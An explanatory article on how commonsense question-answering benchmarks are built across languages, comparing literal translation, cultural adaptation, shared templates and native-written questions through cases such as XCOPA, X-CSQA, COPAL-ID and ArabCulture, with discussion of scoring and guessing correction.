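# Building commonsense question-answering benchmarks in several languages: translation, shared templates and independent writing

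## What do commonsense questions test, and how can they be built in several languages?

A commonsense question-answering benchmark is a set of short questions about everyday life, usually multiple-choice. Researchers use it to test whether a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) knows what most people know without being told. The questions require no schooling, but they can be hard for a model because models learn mostly from writing, and people seldom write down what everybody around them already knows. Until about 2020, nearly all such benchmarks were in English. Researchers have since built them for more than a hundred languages using quite different methods, and the meaning of a score in Swahili or Indonesian depends on the method used.

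Common sense, in this field, is knowledge that most members of a community have. *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark that more than 350 researchers wrote for 141 language varieties, uses a similar definition that includes physical, social and world knowledge. Some of this knowledge is the same in every community. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) call it general commonsense, and their examples are that lemons are sour and that a biological mother is older than her child. The rest, which they call cultural commonsense, depends on customs, laws and objects that change from place to place. Wedding dresses are typically red in China, India and Vietnam, but not in Italy or France. Visitors are expected to bring a gift in Romania, Japan and Russia, but not in the United States or Finland. Cultural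 commonsense feels just as obvious as general commonsense to the people who have it, so a question writer can easily rely on it without noticing.

Even people within one community agree less about common sense than the word "common" suggests. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used the judgments of 2,046 people on 4,407 English statements. Of the 21 people who rated the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it. The paper treats common sense as the beliefs a community jointly upholds. On this view, the "correct" answer to a commonsense question is an estimate of what that community would reply, and the estimate can be wrong.

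### The parts of a question

A multiple-choice question consists of a stem (the question text), a key (the correct answer) and one or more distractors (the wrong answers). In COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), an English set from 2011, the stem gives a premise and asks which of two options is its cause or its result. For example, the stem might say that a man is going to a wedding and ask what happens as a result, with the options that he puts on a suit or that he puts on a shirt made of batik, an Indonesian cloth patterned with wax and dye. The key is the suit if the wedding is in Chicago, but probably the batik shirt if it is in Jakarta. This contrast comes from *COPAL-ID* (2023), by Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues.

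Blind guessing gives an accuracy of one divided by the number of options, which is called the chance level. COPA has two options per question, so its chance level is 50%. CommonsenseQA, a large English set from 2018, has five options and a chance level of 20%. Global PIQA's independently written questions have two options. Native speakers wrote these for their own language, with no counterpart in the others. Its parallel questions, which are the same in every language, have four options.

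### Two ways to score a model

One way to score a language model uses the probability it assigns to each possible continuation of a text. The tester feeds in the stem, computes the probability of each option as a continuation, and counts the model right if the key has the highest probability. Longer options tend to have lower probabilities because they have more pieces to predict, so *Global PIQA* divides the logarithm of each option's probability by the option's length in bytes. This scoring method works on models that have learned only to continue text and cannot yet follow instructions. However, it requires access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold when they offer a model only through an online interface.

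The alternative is to read what the model writes. The tester shows the model the stem and the options and asks for an answer, and a program then searches the reply for the chosen option. Global PIQA allows up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) for the reply, enough for a model to reason before answering.

Scoring by probabilities and scoring by written answers usually agree fairly well, but not always. Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026), in *Macaron*, a benchmark covering 20 countries, scored six small models both ways on the same questions in English and in local languages. For five of the six, multiple-choice accuracy differed by less than four points. The sixth, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, fell in English from 54.2% by probabilities to 38.8% by written answers, but rose in the local languages from 43.4% to 46.3%. The model is therefore about 11 points better in English than in the local languages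 when scored by probabilities, but 7.5 points worse when scored by written answers. Elsetohy and colleagues attribute the English drop to trouble with the answer format. That seems doubtful, since they found that only about 1.4% of this model's answers were unreadable or mis-scored, far too few to account for 15 points. Anyone comparing languages should at least use the same scoring method for all of them.

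### Correcting for guessing

An accuracy of 60% is a modest result with two options and a much better one with five. To put the two on one scale, suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. If *c* is the chance level, its accuracy *a* will on average be *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

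Random guessing now scores 0, a perfect result scores 1, and a model that does worse than chance scores below 0.

The correction can reverse the order of two results. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google (one that anyone can download and run), averaged 84.9% on Global PIQA's independently written questions and 82.4% on its parallel ones, so the parallel questions look slightly harder for it. But the independently written questions have two options, which gives a corrected score of (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. The parallel questions have four, which gives (0.824 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.77, so after correction they are the easier ones for the model. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand audiovisual art, applies the same formula because its questions have different numbers of options.

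Examiners have known the two-option version of the correction for guessing since 1920, and have argued about it for about as long. According to the review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, the main complaint is that it assumes every test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. This assumption fails when test-takers have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and then guesses between the other two, will on average get half the questions right and a corrected score of 0.33, though it knew none of the answers. The correction is good for comparing sets with different numbers of options, but it is a poor measure of how much a model knows.

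### What goes into one score

Suppose a model gets the Jakarta wedding question in Indonesian and picks the suit. It may have misinterpreted the Indonesian, or it may lack information about what guests wear in Jakarta. It may also understand the language and have that information, but fail to connect the place of the wedding with the choice of clothes. Or the question may be flawed, since some men in Jakarta do wear suits to weddings and the stem may not rule those cases out. A single accuracy percentage therefore combines the effects of language ability, local knowledge, reasoning and question quality.

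Researchers differ slightly in how they classify the model abilities that affect a score. Elsetohy and colleagues separate language, cultural grounding and reasoning. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, ask whether a score on translated exam questions reflects proficiency in the language, general knowledge or familiarity with local matters. Scores also depend on question quality, which is a considerable problem in commonsense benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of the answer keys. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), an automatic classifier flagged 18.4% of CommonsenseQA for unclear wording or options, against 2.8% of MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions. Flagged questions still need human review, so 18.4% is not an error rate, but the gap makes sense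 because exam questions, unlike questions about weddings, are usually based on textbook material. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) reports that both humans and models perform poorly and inconsistently on questions whose key differs from the answer that people rate most plausible.

A right answer, like a wrong one, may not show whether a model has common sense. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) examined HellaSwag, an English benchmark in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene. When they deleted the scenes or replaced them with "Lorem ipsum" filler, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, so those choices did not depend on reasoning about the scene.

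A single score cannot separate the four components, but comparing two scores sometimes can, if their questions differ in only one respect. It therefore matters a great deal what a method of building questions keeps the same across languages.

### The wedding question, built four ways

Suppose we start with the English question "A man is going to a wedding. What happens as a result?" and want to produce a question in Indonesian. In the English question, the correct answer is "He puts on a suit" and the distractor is "He puts on swimming trunks."

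In **literal translation**, a translator or a translation program puts the stem and both options into Indonesian as closely as the language allows. Only the wording changes. The situation, the options and the key stay the same, so the man in Jakarta still puts on a suit, and the suit is still the key. Doing the same for ten more languages produces a set of parallel questions.

In **adaptation**, the translator also replaces foreign names, objects or customs with local ones, but usually keeps the source question's structure and line of inference. The suit becomes a batik shirt, the swimming trunks can stay, and the clothes must still be inferred from the occasion. Other kinds of benchmark use adaptation too. *Cultivar* (2026), a benchmark for machine translation, keeps each sentence's structure but changes its cultural content to fit a chosen place. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), which tests how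 well models follow instructions in 30 languages, includes a step for swapping names and locations. Some adaptations go much further. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) describes a Slovenian set with "full localization", in which the makers occasionally rewrote an entire example.

In **template-filling**, writers in each country receive a question with open slots. Macaron has 100 of these templates. One is about what clothes to pack for a visit to [PLACE] in [MONTH], and another is about how many of four listed gifts would suit a [NATIONALITY] friend's wedding. A template for the present example could be "What is a male guest at a wedding in [PLACE] most likely to wear?" An annotator from Jakarta fills in the city, gives the batik shirt as the correct answer and adds distractors from Indonesian life. An annotator from Milan fills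 in Milan and gives a suit as the correct answer. In Macaron, each annotator writes the question in English first and then translates it into the local language, which produces a scenario-aligned pair of questions about the same local situation. Template-filling keeps the template's wording and the intended kind of reasoning fixed, but lets the content vary, including the correct answer.

In independent writing, native speakers write questions from scratch in their own language. Wibowo and colleagues built COPAL-ID this way. A writer in Jakarta might choose clothes for a wedding as the topic, with a batik shirt as the correct answer and a suit, the American answer, as the wrong one. A writer in Nairobi might choose a bus ride, which would leave the Indonesian question without a Swahili counterpart. The writers share a format and instructions, but topic, content, wording and difficulty can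 vary. Global PIQA required at least 100 examples per language, each with one right and one wrong solution and each about something that an average native speaker would probably know.

### From English to the first multilingual sets

Two early commonsense benchmarks were small English sets from 2011: COPA, with 500 development and 500 test questions, and the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Good questions were slow to write, and both sets stayed small until researchers began paying online workers to write them by the thousand. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *COMMONSENSEQA*, collected 12,247 questions this way; people answered 89% of them correctly and the best model of the time 56%. That gap has since disappeared, and some closed models now average over 90% across the languages of Global PIQA. The early work was mostly in English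 and, according to *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), often took a universal or Western point of view. The first versions in other languages were direct translations of the Winograd items into Japanese (2015), French (2017) and Portuguese (2020). Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, in *XCOPA* (2020), translated COPA into 11 languages, including Estonian, Tamil and Quechua, and gave the translators some freedom to substitute local concepts. X-CSR (2021) and XStoryCloze (2022) were also translated from English.

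## What happens to a commonsense question when it is translated?

Most of the first multilingual commonsense sets were translations, and the reasons for translating are still good. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly in English and 74% in Tamil. If different people wrote the two sets, the Tamil set may be harder. Translating the English questions into Tamil keeps the topics and reasoning the same, and lets the tester see which questions the model answered correctly in English but not in Tamil.

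Parallel questions also give a more precise comparison than separate sets. If the model gets *b* questions right only in English and *c* right only in Tamil, out of *N* questions, the gap between the languages is (*b* − *c*) / *N*, because questions with the same outcome in both languages cancel out. With *b* = 50, *c* = 20 and *N* = 500, the gap is 6 points. Its standard error (the typical error from sampling these questions and not others) is about 1.7 points. Two separate sets of 500 questions with the same accuracies would give a standard error of about 2.7 points.

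Translation is also cheap. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) criticize translated test sets in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, but grant that the makers can hire professional translators instead of finding experts in every language. For XCOPA, the translation of COPA into 11 languages, Ponti and colleagues paid about £15 an hour for 12 to 20 hours of work per language, or roughly £180 to £300 for 600 questions.

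### How XCOPA was made

Ponti and colleagues chose 11 languages for variety rather than for the amount of text available online: Estonian, Haitian Creole, Indonesian, Italian, Eastern Apurímac Quechua, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. A trial with online crowd workers gave poor translations, so they hired one translator for each language, a native speaker fluent in English with at least an undergraduate education. Each translator received a spreadsheet with 100 validation questions (for adjusting a model's settings) and 500 test questions.

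For each question, the translator first read the English and chose the more plausible of the two options. The translator then translated the premise and both options into the target language, keeping the same option correct. This order makes the translator work out the causal link before choosing words that have to preserve it. It also produced 11 independent judgments of which option was correct for each question.

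Under the guidelines, translators had to use the same word each time a term was repeated, for example when "hamburger" appeared in the premise and both options. Another rule covered how to express time. In "My eyes became red and puffy", with the option "I was sobbing", the English past continuous shows that the sobbing was already under way. Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Mandarin have no grammatical tense, so translators used the most natural unmarked sentence and left readers to infer the order of events from the situation.

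Under the XCOPA guidelines, translators facing a concept with no equivalent, such as a peach, were to use a loanword if most speakers would understand it. If not, they were to describe the concept ("a juicy fruit") or, failing that, substitute something more familiar that could play the same causal role, such as the santol, a Southeast Asian fruit. The main text of the paper lists these solutions in a different order, with paraphrase first and loanwords last, so it is unclear how strictly the translators followed either order. In the finished dataset, Tamil has a phonetic transcription of "bowling ball", and "faucet" became "pipe" in both Tamil and Haitian Creole. Such substitutions adapt the questions, so XCOPA is not a purely literal translation.

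The English questions assumed American life more often than their writers probably noticed. Ponti and colleagues describe four kinds of foreign content:

- objects for which the language has no term, such as a bowling ball, a hamburger or a lottery
- systems of social rules that the culture lacks, such as the traffic rules behind parallel parking and parking meters
- institutions and their vocabulary, such as mortgages, lobbyists and a judge's gavel
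- idioms, such as "put the caller on hold"

A loanword only partly solves the problem, because it gives Tamil readers a name for a bowling ball but no experience of how heavy one is.

### What the translators agreed on

To measure how often the 11 translators chose the same answer, Ponti and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several people that allows for luck. Let *P* be the share of pairs of translators who agree, averaged over the questions, and let *P*ₑ be the share that would agree by chance. Then

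κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Kappa has the same form as the correction for guessing, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the 100 validation questions, all 11 translators agreed 84 times. Ten questions had one dissenter, five had two, and one had three, so pairs of translators agreed about 96% of the time. If the two options are equally popular, *P*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is about 0.92. The paper reports 0.921 for the validation questions and 0.911 for the test questions. By a common convention, anything above 0.81 is almost perfect agreement.

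These figures come from the translators' labels for the English questions, so the high agreement shows that people from 11 language communities mostly chose the same answers, not that the translations were good. To check the translated text, Ponti and colleagues had four Italian speakers label the Italian version, with a kappa of 0.926 on the validation questions and 0.917 on the test questions. They report no such check for the other ten languages.

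They also looked into why translators had disagreed on 16 of the validation questions. In 14 of them, the cause seemed to be ambiguity unrelated to culture. For example, one question asked whether revealing an anomaly in a case led a detective to finalize his theory or scrap it. In the other two, the translator's background mattered. One asked whether a judge pounded the gavel because the courtroom broke into uproar or because the jury announced its verdict. Someone who has never seen an American trial, even on television, would have little basis for choosing.

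Cultural differences rarely changed the answer, at least for these translators. But the translators were educated and fluent in English, and probably knew more about American courtrooms than most speakers of their languages. The Quechua translator disagreed with the majority on 26 of the 500 test questions (5.2%), while the Indonesian translator never did. When a translator disagreed, the majority's answer became the key, and the translation stayed unchanged with a tag marking the disagreement. This is sensible if the question is ambiguous, but if the Quechua translator was right about what Quechua speakers would expect, the key is wrong for Quechua, and one translator per language is too few to tell which is the case.

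Model results from 2020 also suggest that XCOPA depends little on local knowledge. The best multilingual model scored 59.2% on the Swahili questions, while an English-only model scored 74.2% after Google Translate put them back into English. The English translations evidently kept most of the information a model needed to answer the questions.

### X-CSQA and the appeal to general knowledge

In *Common Sense Beyond English*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021) machine-translated CommonsenseQA and CODAH into 15 more languages. CODAH is an English set in which a model picks the most sensible of four ways to complete a scene. They estimated that human translation would cost around $10,000. Instead, they used DeepL for ten languages and Google Translate for Arabic, Hindi, Swahili, Urdu and Vietnamese. The translated sets, X-CSQA and X-CODAH, have 1,074 and 1,000 test questions per language.

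To catch bad translations, the researchers had programs translate each question back into English and compared the result with the original. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, to calculate a similarity score of up to 1. After reading through the Chinese versions, they set the cut-off at 0.85 and kept only questions that passed in all the languages, so a question that failed in Urdu was also removed from the German set. This keeps the sets parallel but favours questions that are easy to translate.

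Lin and colleagues argued that XCOPA was "arguably more culturally biased" because it deals with events in people's social behaviour, while their own sets mainly test general world knowledge. This is partly right, since what a knife can cut varies less from country to country than what happens in a courtroom. But the English sets also contained local customs. Before translating, Lin and colleagues removed questions that a sentiment classifier rated as non-neutral and questions with keywords about social behaviour, such as weddings. This filter would have removed the wedding question from the previous section. Some of the sets' neutrality therefore comes from these deletions rather than from the kind of knowledge they test.

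No one measured how culturally neutral X-CSQA was. Lin and colleagues inspected test questions in English and Chinese and were confident that few were strongly controversial, but they acknowledged that they had not checked the other languages systematically. XCOPA's translators disagreed for cultural reasons on two in 100 validation questions. X-CSQA has no comparable figure, so the claim that it is less culture-bound is plausible but unproven.

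X-CSQA's wording is a more definite problem. A sample question on USC INK Lab's download page, *The X-CSR Datasets*, asks what will happen to your knowledge with more learning. The options are "headaches", "bigger brain", "education", "growth" and "knowing more", and the answer marked correct is "growth". "Knowing more" seems just as true. Perhaps "growth" is the marked answer because English speakers say that knowledge grows, but other languages may not have the same expression. Such short options also give a translation program very little context.

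This makes scores on translated questions hard to interpret. In 2021 the strongest existing multilingual model that Lin and colleagues tested scored 66.7% on X-CSQA in English, 56.1% in German and 41.6% in Swahili. The gap between English and Swahili probably came partly from the model's poor Swahili and partly from the translation program's, but readers cannot tell from the scores how much each contributed.

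### When five options become one

Translation can also leave a question with no correct answer. *mCSQA* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024), a benchmark of CommonsenseQA-style questions in eight languages, gives the example of a question about how to make a cake, with the options "roast", "broil", "grill", "toast" and "bake". DeepL translated all five into the same Japanese verb, *yaku* (焼く), which covers cooking with dry heat in general, so a model can only guess.

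Distinctions can also be lost in translation from Japanese into English. Sakai and colleagues give a Japanese question about which word for "I" an elderly person would use, with the options *washi*, *watashi*, *boku*, *ore* and *uchi*. Japanese speakers associate *washi* with old men, but in English all five options become "me". Both questions are hard to translate because each depends on a distinction that one language makes with everyday words and the other does not.

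A human translator would notice the problem and might fix the cake question with loanwords such as *rōsuto* and *tōsuto*. But then only "bake" would have a native Japanese verb, and a model could pick it for that reason alone. An automatic filter like the one for X-CSQA might miss the problem. Lin and colleagues chose embeddings partly to tolerate small changes, such as "book" coming back as "novel". That tolerance is reasonable for a whole sentence, but the cake question depends on the small differences between "roast" and "bake".

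Sakai and colleagues made up the cake question as an illustration, but real benchmarks contain less extreme cases. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepL translations of five English benchmarks. In a Danish version of a HellaSwag question, a cleaning action became a feeding action. In a French question about morality, "Wrong" became "Faux", which means "false", so a moral judgment turned into a factual one. In both cases, a model solved the English question but not the translation.

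### Translationese

Even a translation without errors tends to differ from text first written in the target language. Translators often simplify, spell out what the original left implicit, choose conventional phrasing and carry over some of the source's wording. Linguists call the resulting traits translationese.

Artetxe and colleagues tested whether such traits affect scores. They mainly used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. XNLI, the standard multilingual set for this task, consists of English sentence pairs that professional translators put into 14 languages. The translators translated the two sentences of each pair independently, so a word that occurred in both English sentences could become two different words. This matters because models learn to treat shared words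 as a sign that the second sentence follows from the first.

The researchers trained one version of XLM-R, a multilingual model, on the original English examples, and others on English examples that had been machine-translated into Spanish or Finnish and back. Back-translation made the training text more like XNLI's translated test text, and average accuracy on XNLI rose from 81.0% to about 83%. To check whether the improvement was general, they had Spanish speakers write 2,490 new test examples directly in Spanish. On these, the model trained on the original examples scored 81.0% and those trained on back-translated text scored 81.4% and 80.8%, so back-translation had helped only with translated text.

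Professional translators then put the Spanish examples into English. The model with ordinary English training scored 77.5% on this English version, 3.5 points below its score on the Spanish originals. It did worse in the language of its training examples, presumably because the English text was now the translation.

The model's mistakes fit the explanation about shared words. In a third of the XNLI pairs, the second sentence follows from the first. The model gave that answer for 32.4% of pairs in English, but for only 27.0% on average in the other languages. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that XNLI had exaggerated how much worse multilingual models were outside English.

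Artetxe and colleagues found weaker effects in question answering based on a passage, where translators had seen the question together with the relevant text. XCOPA has similar protection, because one translator handled all three sentences of each question and had to preserve any repetition of words. For new benchmarks, Artetxe and colleagues recommend writing original text in every language, or writing in a language other than English and translating it into the rest. For benchmarks that do start from English, they recommend at least translating each document as a whole.

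### Do these effects persist?

The 2020 figures do not apply directly to current tests. The models in those experiments had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of a single task, which is probably how they learned to rely on shared words. Testers now usually give a model the questions without any such training, and translation programs have improved.

In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) tested whether translated questions inflate newer models' scores by preserving English cues that the models recognize. They used English and Chinese questions, mostly from MMLU. Three OpenAI models answered English questions and then the same questions after they had been translated into Chinese and back. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 4.4. Without one model that often failed to return a readable answer, the drop was 1.5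 points and the interval included zero.

In a better-controlled experiment, a language model rewrote 119 translated Chinese questions in more natural Chinese while keeping their content. Five models gained 2.5 points on average, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on questions that Lin and colleagues classed as having many traces of translation and fell by 1.5 points on those with few. However, they classed a question as having many traces if all three OpenAI models had solved it in English and at least one had failed in Chinese. Models tend to do better on a second try at questions selected because they failed the first time, so part of the 10.3-point gain might have appeared even if the rewriting had no effect. The experiment does not rule out a small effect, and if anything the translated wording made the questions harder rather than inflating the scores.

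The evidence about translation errors is stronger. Thellmann and colleagues had language models mark errors in 651 translated questions and compared these with the answers of eight models. They controlled for language, dataset, model, flaws in the English source and whether the same model had solved the English original. An error was associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, depending on which model had marked the errors. GPT-5.2, whose markings came closest to those of professional linguists, marked at least one error in 63% of the questions. Its markings give an estimated drop of 6.76 points per affected question, or an average of about 4.3 points across all questions (0.63 × 6.76).

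That figure is approximate, because even GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with the linguists about where the errors were, and questions that are hard to translate may also be harder in other ways. The calculation covers exam, science and mathematics questions but not HellaSwag, whose distractors are often odd on purpose. Still, with an error rate this high, translation alone could account for a four-point gap between English and Danish. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed when Thellmann and colleagues removed the estimated effect of errors, so a flawed translation may still be good enough for choosing between models.

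That reassurance applies only to the knowledge that the English questions cover. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on tests first written in Nordic and Baltic languages. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.89 for Swedish university entrance and professional exams, but 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. The format may explain part of the difference, since the questions about Sweden were the only ones without multiple-choice options. But better translation would not add Swedish people and events to MMLU, and even a perfect Indonesian translation of COPA would still mention parking meters and gavels rather than batik.

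## What does it take to write the questions separately in each language?

Questions translated from English can't test some of what Indonesians know, because it has no English source. The idiom *gigit jari*, literally "bite finger", describes someone who can only look on helplessly. Wibowo and colleagues built a question around it for COPAL-ID, their Indonesian benchmark in the format of COPA. Thieves have just broken into a neighbour's house, and the options are *Dia cuma bisa gigit jari* ("He can only bite his fingers") and *Dia menggigit jarinya* ("He bit his finger"). Indonesians recognize the idiom in the first option and take the second literally. Translated word for word into English, both options describe a man biting his finger, so the question would no longer work.

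Independent writing also covers objects and procedures unfamiliar to English-speaking writers. In another COPAL-ID question, a man updates his *KK*, a legal document that lists everyone in a household, and the options are that he has just married or that he has just graduated from college. Only the marriage would change that list, so the inference is easy for anyone who knows what the document is. A translator could put this question into English with a short explanation, but would have no reason to think of it while translating COPA.

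### How five writers made COPAL-ID

Wibowo and colleagues divided local knowledge into three categories. Local terminology covers terms that residents know and outsiders mostly do not, such as *KK* and the names of dishes, places and public figures. Culture covers customs, such as kissing a parent's hand before leaving for school. Language covers idioms and ambiguous words, such as *gigit jari*. Of the 559 finished questions, 367 involve terminology, 282 culture and 106 language, with some in more than one category.

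The five writers had grown up in Indonesia and knew Jakarta well. Each had to write at least 110 questions, half about causes and half about effects. Two of the other writers then reviewed each question without knowing its author or the intended answer, choosing the more plausible option and commenting on any problems. If either reviewer chose the wrong option or raised a concern, all five discussed the question and accepted it, reworded it or sent it back.

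The reviewers rejected a question about a signalling failure delaying trains because they considered it true anywhere and therefore not Indonesian enough. Another rejected question asked where someone goes to pray on a Sunday, with a church as the correct answer and a *vihara* (a Buddhist temple) as the distractor, but both hold Sunday services. A third asked why Jakarta is quiet during Eid, but its distractor was a parade, which nobody would expect to be quiet.

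To find repeated ideas, a program compared the wording of all the questions, giving more weight to rare words, and sorted similar ones into 71 groups of two to five. The writers read each group. They kept two questions about dengue fever because the situations differed, but dropped one of two nearly identical questions about kissing a parent's hand. Finally, they rewrote every question in colloquial Jakartan Indonesian, which people in the city use more in conversation than standard Indonesian.

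People familiar with Jakarta then answered the questions, with two people answering each version. Their accuracy was 95.0% on the standard version and 95.6% on the colloquial one. This is a proper but small human baseline, since none of them had written the questions. A typical participant got about 28 questions wrong, and some of those questions may be flawed or too obscure.

### Why did models do worse than on the translated questions?

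Wibowo and colleagues compared COPAL-ID with the Indonesian part of XCOPA, using models from early 2024 or before. These included BLOOMZ, a general multilingual model, and SeaLLM and Sailor, which were designed for Southeast Asian languages.

| Model | Indonesian XCOPA (%) | COPAL-ID (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 5.1 |
| ChatGPT | 90.8 | 76.7 | 14.1 |
| XLM-R Large | 79.4 | 64.2 | 15.2 |
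| BLOOMZ 7B | 76.2 | 66.9 | 9.3 |
| SeaLLM 7B | 77.8 | 73.2 | 4.6 |
| Sailor 7B | 76.8 | 73.9 | 2.9 |

Every model did worse on COPAL-ID. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, since the standard error of the gap is only about 1.4 points even for GPT-4. Wibowo and colleagues attribute the difference to missing cultural knowledge, but the two sets also differ in other ways that could lower the COPAL-ID scores.

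XLM-R Large has the widest gap, but its comparison is also the least fair. This older model needs training on the task before it can answer. Neither set includes training questions, so the researchers trained it on Indonesian questions that GPT-4 had generated in COPA's style. They then chose the training settings that gave the best results on XCOPA's Indonesian questions. Both steps probably favoured XCOPA, so some of the 15-point gap may have nothing to do with Indonesian customs.

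GPT-4 and ChatGPT had no such training, but their training data may have included the XCOPA questions. When Wibowo and colleagues ran their tests in September 2023, COPA had been public for 12 years and XCOPA for three, while COPAL-ID was new. OpenAI has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check how much this affected the models' scores.

The prompt also had a large effect. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 83.0% on COPAL-ID. An instruction to answer like someone accustomed to Jakartan culture raised this to 86.6%, and adding five worked examples raised it to 92.1%. That 9-point range is wider than GPT-4's 5-point gap between the two sets. Because the instruction alone raised the score, GPT-4 apparently had the information needed for some questions but did not treat the story as set in Jakarta.

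Finally, the writers deliberately made the questions hard for outsiders. Their guidelines required wrong options to be obviously wrong to natives "but difficult to guess for foreigners". That is reasonable for a test of local knowledge, but the size of the gap therefore partly depends on how well the writers followed this instruction. Wibowo and colleagues also give no human score for the Indonesian XCOPA, so it is unclear whether Indonesians find COPAL-ID harder than XCOPA.

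Still, two results suggest that local knowledge accounts for part of the gap. SeaLLM and Sailor scored about the same as BLOOMZ on XCOPA but 6 to 7 points higher on COPAL-ID. If COPAL-ID were just harder in general, all three models should have dropped by about the same amount.

BLOOMZ and Sailor also scored lower when COPAL-ID was machine-translated into English. With English examples in the prompt, BLOOMZ fell from 65.7% on the Indonesian questions to 56.5% on the translations, and Sailor fell from 73.9% to 59.6%. On XCOPA's Swahili questions, by contrast, an English-only model given English translations beat the best multilingual model. Machine translation evidently loses some of the information in COPAL-ID, such as the difference between biting one's fingers and *gigit jari*.

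None of this measures how much of the gap is cultural. It would help to have a third set of questions, written in Indonesian by the same five people but with no local content. The difference in scores between that set and COPAL-ID would give a closer estimate of the effect of local knowledge, because the questions would have the same authors, language and age.

COPAL-ID contains one well-controlled comparison, between its standard and colloquial versions. The situations and answers are the same and people found both versions equally easy, but BLOOMZ's accuracy fell from 66.9% on the standard version to 58.7% on the colloquial one, and Sailor's fell from 73.9% to 66.1%. GPT-4's fell by only a point. A benchmark that used only standard Indonesian would not reveal the open models' trouble with the colloquial language.

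### ArabCulture and the effect of different writers

COPAL-ID covers one city. Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture*, applied a similar method to 13 countries, from Morocco to Yemen. They hired two writers per country, all native speakers who had lived there for at least ten years and whose parents were also from and living in the country. The questions are in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arab countries share.

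Each question in the resulting set, ArabCulture, has a one-sentence premise and three continuations. All three must be grammatical and free of contradictions, but only one may be culturally accurate for the country. The writers worked from a common list of 54 subtopics, including weddings, food and traditional games. This keeps the topics from differing too much between countries, though it does not control the difficulty of each question.

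The researchers planned for 26 writers to produce 150 questions each, or 3,900 in total, and 3,606 passed the first check. Each writer then answered the questions written by the other writer from the same country, and could look things up. The researchers discarded the 124 questions that the second writer got wrong, leaving 3,482. The reported human accuracy of 100% follows from this filter. The agreement before filtering, about 96.6% (3,482 out of 3,606), is more informative, but it comes from people who wrote for the same project and could consult sources.

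GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90.0% when the prompt named the country and 88.5% when it did not, where chance is 33.3%. The small difference is odd, because a question with one correct answer for Tunisia should be hard to answer without knowing the country. Sadallah and colleagues acknowledge that landmarks and national events in some questions reveal the country. The best open-weight model, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, scored about 80% when it chose a letter but only 40% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the continuations.

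Sadallah and colleagues also had annotators mark whether each question applied to one country or several. They report that 46% of the questions are specific to one country, but their figures for the individual countries add up to about 36%. Models usually did worse on the country-specific questions. In the Levant, Qwen scored 69.9% on them and 86.7% on the rest. One would expect this if widely shared customs appear more often in training text.

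The share of country-specific questions ranges from 5.9% for Jordan to 75.5% for Yemen. Jordan may have few customs that its neighbours lack, or the Jordanian writers may have preferred familiar subjects. The two countries' sets therefore test rather different things, and a higher score on Jordan's set would not show that a model answers questions specific to Jordan more accurately than questions specific to Yemen.

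Comparing only the questions that apply to several countries should remove much of this difference, but large gaps remain. On those questions, GPT-4o scored 97.8% for Jordan, 82.1% for Lebanon and 80.9% for Tunisia. The customs they cover also exist in other Arab countries, so ignorance of Lebanon can't fully explain the 16-point gap between Lebanon and Jordan. The Lebanese writers may have written harder questions. With two writers per country, it is almost impossible to separate the effect of the country from the effect of the writers. Macaron's shared templates are one attempt to limit such differences between writers.

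Part of a model's score may also reflect practice with the format. Almheiri, Elbadry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, found that examples from Indonesia and the United States could help models with multiple-choice questions about the Arab world at least as much as Arab examples did. They take this as evidence that cultural common sense transfers between cultures. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from the examples how to handle such questions, since knowing American customs is little help in answering a question about lunch in Algeria.

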